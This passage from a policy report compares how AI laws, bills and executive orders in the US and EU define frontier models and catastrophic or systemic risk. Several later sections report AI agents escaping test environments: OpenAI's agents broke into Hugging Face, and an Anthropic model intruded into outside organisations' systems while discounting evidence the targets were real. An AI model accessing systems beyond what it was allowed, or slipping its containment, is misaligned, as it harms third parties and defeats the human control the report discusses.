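Ordinary regulators also weigh benefits against risks, and a fixed limit could keep a model that would save many lives off the market because of a small risk. But nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so a developer could pass by choosing an optimistic estimate. The definition also ignores who gains and who loses. A model's customers and shareholders might receive most of the benefits, while the people near an attack would bear the risk.

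The standard also restores a distinction between extinction and smaller catastrophes. Under the definition in California's SB 53, a developer can treat the two alike, but an assessor who must consider magnitude would have to give extinction far more weight. The federal definition of "catastrophic risk" still starts at 51 victims, but the new duty requires assessors to consider how many more there could be.

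The bill gives assessors a strong reason to be careful. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified failed to meet the standard. The assessor could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

Supporters of this system didn't want Congress to settle the details permanently. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," said Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He preferred a competitive market of verifiers. If verifiers develop their own methods, "acceptable" may mean somewhat different things to different firms, even though Congress has defined it only once.

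### Shared definitions and the argument over state law

The June draft would have *preempted* state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, meaning states could not have enforced them for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the laws in California, New York and Illinois most. The draft had largely copied its definitions from those laws.

Critics focused on this clause. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but objected to preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would displace so much state law.

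The shared vocabulary makes it easier to see what states stood to lose. The June draft would have changed incident reporting and verification regardless of what "catastrophic risk" meant. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while the draft gave them 15 days unless someone was in imminent danger. Displacing the state deadlines would have given developers 12 more days, but the draft would also have added licensed verifiers, which none of the three states requires.

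By early December, none of the three main federal proposals still preempted stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, who called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. States could therefore keep adding duties, and could keep or change the definitions.

### Three heavier proposals

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte, who had led the July version, did not formally join the new one. Also on November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

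The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet standards set by the government, whose evaluators would test them before internal use as well as before release. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

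*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency among the SAFE AI Act's requirements. California's law established the same kinds of duties, but the announcement defines neither "frontier model" nor "catastrophic risk". Hashim and colleagues compare what the three bills would require companies to do, but that comparison doesn't show whether the bills keep California's definitions.

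Those definitions may be of little use for some of the new duties. The SAFE AI Act would let officials require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and a definition based on the number of victims doesn't help officials set such limits. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies. Hashim and colleagues mention no minimum amount of damage. If there is none, a developer could be liable for a model that broke into one firm's servers and did $2 million in damage, although California's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk is 500 times that amount.

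### A definition from another source

Not everyone in Congress started from California's text. A Senate draft from July 2026, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), defines a "frontier artificial intelligence model" by what it can do, with no compute threshold. The term covers a model, or a system that combines several, that performs very well at "tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It also covers a model that someone could modify to do so.

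The wording is very similar to the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's executive order, so it remained in use under a different label after the order was revoked.

This is another case of copying, but it counts against the stronger claim that the first successful statute fixes a term's meaning. Ten months after SB 53 became law, a Senate draft still defined frontier models by how dangerous they are, as researchers had proposed in 2023. The hacking model in the earlier example, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would be a frontier model under the Senate draft but not under SB 53.

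### One release under six texts

Suppose a company wants to release a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company earns $1 billion a year and has spent $4 billion on AI over three years. Its tests suggest the model might help someone make a pathogen. The table lists the main requirements that would affect the release if every text were in force and applied to the company.

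| Text | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report on the model that summarises the risk assessment |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same, and file a disclosure statement and pay a fee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework and a report on the model, file ownership information, and undergo independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Publish a framework and a report on the model, and hire a yearly auditor; the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model if the risk were imminent |
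| SAFE AI Act | Let government evaluators test the model, and meet the government's safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release |

The first four texts use the same label for the danger, the same casualty figure and the same compute threshold, but their requirements range from publishing documents to obeying an emergency order. The last two texts require more, though they may use different definitions.

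The common wording makes compliance easier. Cooley could explain New York's law largely by listing where it departs from California's, and concluded that a company could use one coordinated compliance programme for both. Later texts have also largely kept California's figures and phrases, including some that nobody publicly justified. Legislators changed the conditions around them more readily, as the two federal texts show, and changed the duties most freely. A company that hears of a new law on "catastrophic risk" from "frontier models" can make a good guess at the number of victims in the definition, but not at whether it will have to publish a document or ask for permission.

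## United States executive orders from 2023 to 2026

New York, Illinois and Congress took their compute threshold from California, which had taken it from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. That order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required reporting on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office and, about sixteen months later, signed an order on much the same kind of model.

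### One label with two definitions

Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what it could do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data and be usable in many contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one with the underlying ability to help with a pathogen still met the definition even if it refused every request to do so.

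The reporting duty depended on a temporary compute threshold, not on that definition. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Three imaginary models show how far apart the two tests could be.

| Model | Dangerous-capability definition | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, 2 × 10^26 operations, no dangerous skills | Not met | Met |
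| Coding model, 5 × 10^25 operations, very strong at hacking | Met, if it has tens of billions of weights | Not met |
| Protein-design model, 2 × 10^23 operations, trained only on biological sequences | Probably not met, because its data are not broad | Met |

The coding model exactly fits the capability definition, but its developer did not have to report to the government. The developer of the protein model did have to report, even though that model probably wasn't a "dual-use foundation model". Someone who read only the definition of that term would have been wrong about the reporting requirement for all three models.

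### What companies had to report

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights against theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on testing, these reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and whether the model could copy itself.

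Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. The temporary threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

The order's vocabulary was broader than these fairly narrow duties. Its eight principles included workers' rights, privacy and civil rights as well as safety, and its definition of red-teaming mentioned "discriminatory outputs". But discrimination was not among the four subjects on the temporary list of test results. People who wanted "safety" to include everyday harms had a good deal of influence on the order's principles and instructions to agencies, but much less on what AI developers had to report.

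### What the revocation removed

Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Biden's order had instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence. The revocation removed that instruction but left the statute in place. The department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final version, so no final rule preserved the reporting requirement.

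The effect of the revocation on other texts depended on how they had borrowed the order's definition. A bill that repeated the order's wording or numerical threshold was unaffected. A bill that defined its models "as in Executive Order 14110" would have referred to a revoked document, and its drafters would have had to write a new definition. Biden's order had borrowed more safely, taking its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a statute that the revocation did not affect.

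State legislators then kept the number from the order's definition, while Senator Warner's office kept the language about dangerous capabilities in the Senate draft it published in July 2026. Both could reuse the definition whether or not the order was in force.

### "Dominance" and "bias" in the orders of 2025

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order. The text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy. "Safe" gradually disappeared from federal titles, including the name of the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, but "secure" remained. The June 2026 order does not contain "safe" or "safety", but its title and stated policy both contain "security".

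In Biden's order, "bias" meant unfair treatment of people, for example in hiring or housing. Under Trump, it came to mean a political slant in a model's answers. In July 2025 he signed an order against what its title called "woke AI", which required agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later order, from June 2026, summarises the July 2025 order as keeping the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

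The order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), used this newer sense against state laws written with the older one in mind. Its Federal Register text says that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" "may even force AI models to produce false results". Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 40% from another because the groups' average incomes differ in its data. A Colorado regulator might treat the gap as possible evidence of bias. Someone who follows the order might say that closing the gap would introduce bias by making the model misstate who is likely to repay.

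This word changed meaning between two presidents' orders, and a duty used the new meaning, which makes it one of the better examples for the view that meaning shapes law. But the duty applied to companies selling language models to the government, not to developers in general, and the new meaning arrived with a new administration that already opposed the older policy. The change in meaning may have expressed that opposition rather than caused it.

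Another objection in the December order was that state regulation creates a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". This description fits laws on discrimination and consumer protection better than laws on frontier models, whose definitions were about to become more alike. An executive order also can't repeal a state statute. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act that month, and California's SB 53 took effect in January.

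### The May draft and the June order

Federal policy turned back towards oversight in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said had found thousands of software vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model could also work out how to exploit them, which shortens the time hackers need to mount an attack. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails.

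Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21, and several companies had planned to send executives to the signing. According to Fortune (2026), he cancelled the event, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) quoted him as fearing the draft "could have been a blocker" and reported that the only new element in the version signed on June 2 was a provision on hiring cybersecurity specialists.

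The largest known difference between the draft and the signed order was a shorter period of government access. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that under the draft, developers would have been asked to give the government "covered frontier models" up to 90 days before release. The signed order kept that term but shortened the period to up to 30 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also describes the signed text as scaling down federal oversight.

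### How a model becomes "covered"

The order's tests of hacking ability are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered. A developer therefore has to ask the government whether its model qualifies, whereas it could work that out itself from the compute figure in Biden's order.

The 30 days are counted back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before public release. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, the government's access could start on September 1. Officials would also help choose the partners, because the order treats these models as defensive tools as well as dangers. It asks agencies to make them available, where appropriate, to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities,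 so that they can find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The Congressional Research Service describes the models, which Trump's order calls "covered", as potential "dual-use tools", the same adjective Biden's order used.

The order's clause against mandatory licensing gave up little because, as Just Security points out, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. Biden's order did cite a statute for its reporting requirements, but a duty to report information is much smaller than a duty to get permission.

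### What the agencies produced by August

The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

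According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework describes a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "a national security risk". During the 30-day review, the company would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

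If this account is right, the label's coverage changed within two months. The order's test concerns only hacking, whereas "national security risks" could include help with a biological weapon. But the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. An open and a closed model with the same score on the hacking tests could both have qualified under the order, but only the closed one would qualify under the framework. This omission is awkward because a developer can't recall downloaded weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

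| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Framework, as reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model | Covered frontier model |
| What brings a model in | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Result on classified hacking tests | Closed-source, state-of-the-art, national security risk |
| Can a developer tell in advance? | Yes, from planned compute | Only by asking the government | Not reliably, because key terms are undefined |
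| What the government gets | Information about training, security and tests | Access to the model for up to 30 days | Access, preferably to a near-final model |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | No |

Even the companies at the August meeting may have trouble quoting the framework. They had marked up a draft, but the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final copy, so they are working largely from memory, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September. The final copy also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release. One such incident occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a pre-release test.

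By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered. In late August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) had reported that the agency wanted to see every model. If developers agreed, the threshold would no longer determine which models officials look at.

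### Proposals for a less secret test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. It also calls for published criteria for "trusted partners", a term the order doesn't define.

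An outside assessor might improve the test, but developers still couldn't read it. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking benchmarks classified but publishing a screen based on compute or capability, so that companies know whether to expect a review. This would restore the useful part of Biden's definition. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which skills worry the government most. Those concerns apply much less to a screen that only tells companies when to contact the government.

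### How voluntary the scheme is

Critics doubt that companies can refuse in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The company added that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). Earlier that month, the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an episode the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic".

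Both events happened before officials had finished the framework, so they are evidence of pressure outside it, not of how it works. They do show how narrow the clause against licensing is. It limits what officials can claim one section of the order authorises, but does not affect export controls, other legal powers or a telephone call from the White House. Just Security expects courts to block a permit system that has no basis in statute, but there would be no such system for a court to block if a company gave in to informal pressure.

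"From mandatory reporting to voluntary access" therefore accurately describes the two orders, but it may make the change sound more like deregulation than it was. Biden's order required a developer to send the government facts about its model, whereas under Trump's a developer may choose to hand over the model itself and restrict its own staff while officials examine it.

### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

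On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order directing agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Almost nothing else has changed so far, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain the same for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, which put the deadline at November 28.

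*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The statutory definition of AI is far wider. It includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals that people set, so a program that sorts benefit claims would qualify. An agency that follows the order literally now calls that program "super intelligence", although its legal treatment has not changed. Trump has called people who avoid the term "the enemy", but Giella found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI".

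If Congress later restricted "superintelligence" in the older sense, and the adviser's definition covered every AI system, a court might have to decide which definition applied.

### The president, the models and the words

The change of president is enough to explain the revocation, which did not depend on any argument about what "dual-use foundation model" should mean.

A change of president can't explain the June 2026 order, because Trump was in office both before and after the turn towards oversight. The arrival of models with strong hacking skills is a much better explanation. The testing agreements and the order came within two months of Mythos, one such model, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to strengthen cyber defences as these models exposed weaknesses. The order's contents also fit this explanation,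 since besides the hacking tests it sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and tells prosecutors to prioritise AI-assisted computer crime. A general shift in how people used the word "safety" would not explain this focus on hacking.

The models made some response likely, but they don't explain why it was voluntary or why 90 days became 30. Trump's stated worry about losing the lead over China is a more direct explanation. The label didn't cause the secrecy, which came partly from the switch to a test of hacking ability, since a compute figure works just as well when everyone knows it, and partly from a choice not to publish even a rough screen.

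The preference for "security" over "safety" may have influenced which dangers the June order covers. Biden's definition included biological weapons and models that evade human control, but the June order's test includes neither. An administration that still spoke of AI safety might have added them. But an order written in a hurry after Mythos might have concentrated on hacking regardless of its drafters' preferred vocabulary. And if the reports about "national security risks" are correct, officials were willing to look beyond hacking two months later without changing the label.

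## The European Union's AI Act

An EU law usually takes years to pass because three institutions have to agree on it, whereas a president can sign or revoke an executive order in a day. The European Commission proposes a text, then the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position and negotiate a common version. For the AI Act, this process produced four main texts between 2021 and 2024, with three different labels for general models.

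### One hiring program under four texts

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to a software firm, which uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI *systems* according to their intended purpose. It classed systems used in hiring as "high-risk", so a software firm that built a hiring program on another company's model would have had to manage the program's risks, check its data, document how it worked and make human oversight possible. The model's developer would have had no obligations, because the proposal had no category for a model without a particular purpose.

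The Council's position of December 2022 added the term "general purpose AI system" for a system that performs widely useful functions, such as translation or answering questions. If customers might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its developer had to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would later adapt for these systems. A developer was exempt if, in good faith, it ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

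Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The position used the researchers' term "foundation model" and placed duties on every developer of such a model, however customers used it. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The developer in the example would have had to check its model for sex discrimination before anyone used it to build a hiring program.

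The final text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which it defines as a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The two terms cover much the same models, but the duty to assess and reduce risks now applies only to models "with systemic risk".

| Text | Label | Developers of general models with duties | Main duties |
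|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None | None, unless they sold a system for a regulated purpose | Depended on that purpose |
| Council, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | Those whose systems might have high-risk uses | Adapted high-risk requirements |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | All | Reduce risks, control data quality, limit energy use, register the model |
| Final Act, 2024, lower tier | General-purpose AI model | All, with exceptions for open-source models | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data |
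| Final Act, 2024, upper tier | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Those with the most capable models | The above, and evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against attack |

Parliament's definition described a foundation model as "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". California's SB 53 uses both phrases, even though European negotiators had dropped this wording almost two years before California's legislators used it.

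The move from systems to models also made it important to define where a model ends and a system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and official documents and counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. It found that laws often define particular kinds of model, such as general-purpose ones, without defining a model itself. This matters when a company adds tools or filters to someone else's model, because its duties depend on whether it has changed the model or only the system around it.

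### What "systemic risk" covers

The Act's definition of systemic risk has several conditions:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact must come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
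- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

The Act's definition of systemic risk adds public security to Parliament's list of things to protect and no longer names the environment or democracy. Unlike the American definitions of catastrophic risk, it sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. If 5,000 employers used hiring programs built on one model that gave women lower scores, the harm to fundamental rights could count as systemic even though nobody was injured.

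The developer could reasonably reply that much simpler programs also discriminate, so discrimination may not be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. A regulator could answer that employers trust a highly capable model with decisions they would never give to a simple one, so its bias spreads further. The Act doesn't settle which of them is right, and people could also reasonably disagree about what counts as a significant effect on fundamental rights.

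### How a model enters the upper tier

The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a figure that becomes outdated as training methods improve. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this test or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

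The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters (the model's weights)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other tests of capability, including autonomy and access to tools
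- reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations is below the threshold, but the Commission could still consider designating it if 15,000 European businesses had registered to use it. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* explains that the developer can ask for a reassessment after designation.

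These criteria measure a model's size, ability and reach, not whether it threatens anyone's health or rights. The values in the definition of systemic risk therefore have little effect on which models the upper tier covers. They matter afterwards, when the developer has to decide which risks to look for.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change this test. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the text as of July 27, marks no changes to the classification rules or the threshold. The Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the package was still under negotiation, that this delay would not directly affect enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. In the hiring example, the model's developer therefore has enforceable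 duties under the Act in December 2026 while the software firm's high-risk duties are still a year away, even though the 2021 proposal would have regulated only the firm.

### From six listed risks to four

The Act requires the Commission's AI Office, which enforces it, to encourage codes of practice that explain how developers can comply. Independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose models, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. But the upper tier's duties are so general ("assess and mitigate possible systemic risks") that much of their practical content comes from the code.

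The first draft of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on November 14, 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The final safety chapter of July 2025 specified only four (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025).

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Specified |
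| Cyber offence | Listed | Specified |
| Loss of control | Listed | Specified |
| Manipulation | Listed | Specified, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Not specified, but named as a capability that could be a source of risk |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Not specified, but non-discrimination is an example to consider and bias is a possible source of risk |

Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, says the drafters "seesawed" over systemic risk and that early drafts also included infringements of fundamental rights. The third draft, in March 2025, put discrimination on a list of risks that developers could consider but did not have to. The final Code partly reversed this. Signatories must examine five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and must draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and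 democratic processes. The examples also include concentration of power, which California's definition of catastrophic risk mostly leaves out.

According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters chose risks at that stage by considering whether each was specific to high-impact capabilities, whether major international reports recognised it, and whether a model's developer could assess it. Discrimination fits some of these considerations poorly. A software firm that builds a hiring program on the model decides what data the program sees and how many applicants it rejects, so the model's developer can't measure the whole effect in advance. But manipulation stayed on the list, even though the developer can't measure its whole effect in advance either, because it depends heavily on who uses the model and for what.

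The four specified risks closely match the four examples of dangerous capabilities in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues: weapons, tailored disinformation, cyberattacks and evading human control. Anderljung was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the Code. The resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters worked from the paper, but the Act directed them to take account of "international approaches", which allowed researchers' and officials' usage to influence the Code. The Code is better evidence than most American texts that meaning shapes law, because a wide definition was already in force and the drafters interpreted it largely in terms of the dangers that people in AI safety had been discussing.

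### What a company must do for a listed risk

Under the Code, a signatory has to treat each of the four specified risks as systemic. To identify other systemic risks, it lists candidates from the five broad types, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which ones meet the Act's definition. If the developer in the hiring example concludes that discrimination does not meet the definition, it still has to describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified risks, but the Code does not require it to test the model for discrimination as a systemic risk.

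If a company concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk, most of the remaining steps are the same as for a cyberattack. The company must develop scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

The one remaining difference is that, for a specified risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For hacking, a hypothetical lower tier might be exploiting known software flaws, and a higher one finding and exploiting new flaws without help. The company must also estimate when it expects one of its models to pass the highest tier reached so far. For discrimination, which isn't a specified risk, the company may use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. For example, it could set a maximum gap between the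 model's scores for equally qualified men and women.

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. This requirement is stricter than the laws California and New York passed, because both states dropped proposed bans on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Letting the company write its own test for "acceptable" weakens the requirement, though the company must justify the test to the AI Office. Ansari cites Carey's argument that relying on systemic risk lets private companies make critical decisions about what counts as a risk.

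In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that systemic risk must mean the same for all developers, including those that don't sign the voluntary Code, and suggested that the list of risks might belong in the Office's guidelines instead. The final Code kept the list. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, is therefore still bound by the Act's broad definition but hasn't committed to the Code's four priorities. Those priorities also changed between drafts without a vote in Parliament, which had wanted every developer of a foundation model to reduce risks to fundamental rights.

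### "Loss of control" and alignment

The American laws mostly use "loss of control" without defining it. The Code defines it as the risk that people will no longer be able "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The "or" makes this definition fairly broad. A company that can switch a model off at any moment but can't get it to follow instructions reliably has lost control in this sense, even if nobody is hurt.

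The definition lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and "misalignment with human intent or values". The Act's recital on systemic risks refers only to alignment with human intent. The Code's list of risky tendencies has separate entries for intent and values, and gives disregard for fundamental rights as its example of misalignment with values.

The difference would matter for the earlier example of a model that a company builds to defraud pensioners, which stays under control but conflicts with most people's values. Under the Code, the company would have to consider that misalignment as a possible source of systemic risk. The company would still have to decide whether the resulting fraud was large enough, and specific enough to highly capable models, to count as a systemic risk.

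### The first cases since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

When enforcement began, the Commission described the upper tier more broadly than the Code's list does. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks in its examples of large-scale harms that developers must address. An announcement can't amend the Code, but it might worry a signatory that had decided discrimination was not a systemic risk.

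The first known inquiries under these powers concerned escaped agents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, one of whose models had entered three outside organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

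The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 to discuss what the Commission called "incidents of loss of control of models". OpenAI's incident fits the Code's definition fairly well, since its agents left the environment meant to contain them. Anthropic's incident is harder to classify. The company says it had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that attacks a real company while believing the target is fake may be following its instructions, although Anthropic also found that its models had discounted evidence that the targets were real.

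### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

Whether these incidents broke the Act may depend less on the meaning of "loss of control" than on the Act's exclusions for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents because they happened during tests.

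People familiar with the Commission's preparations take a different view. They hold that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Act's wording gives this view some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use, and the Code's duties cover a model's whole life, including development before release.

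Suppose a company tests a model in June, the model breaks into a hospital's computers, and the company releases it in the EU in September. On the lawyers' reading, the June test is outside the Act. On the wider reading, the September release brings the model under the Act, and the company must show that it had also assessed the risks from development. Even the wider reading doesn't cover a model that the company never releases, because the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of general-purpose models, and an unreleased research model doesn't count as a general-purpose model. A company could therefore keep its most dangerous model in the laboratory and have no duties under this part of the Act.

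Article 2(8)'s exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that reaches the outside world by accident, such as one that attacks a real hospital, fits that definition poorly. The case for the exemption is weaker if the model was already on the European market at the time, since Article 2(8) covers only work before release.

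As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, while Bloomberg's sources expected a decision in December or January.

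## Whether changed words or political bargaining changed the duties

Drafters in the EU, California and New York often changed an AI law's words and its duties in the same amendment, so the texts alone can't show whether one change caused the other. Companies' letters, officials' explanations and press reports of the negotiations are better evidence. For the three state bills, these sources mostly suggest that political bargaining changed the duties.

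### What would count as evidence

Suppose engineers who once used "severe hazard" for any deadly flood from a dam begin to use it only for floods caused by a collapse. The legislature then limits its ban on filling dams to those that might collapse. Three facts together would make a good case that the engineers' usage caused the change:

- The engineers' usage changed before the amendment.
- Legislators or their staff referred to the new usage when they explained the amendment.
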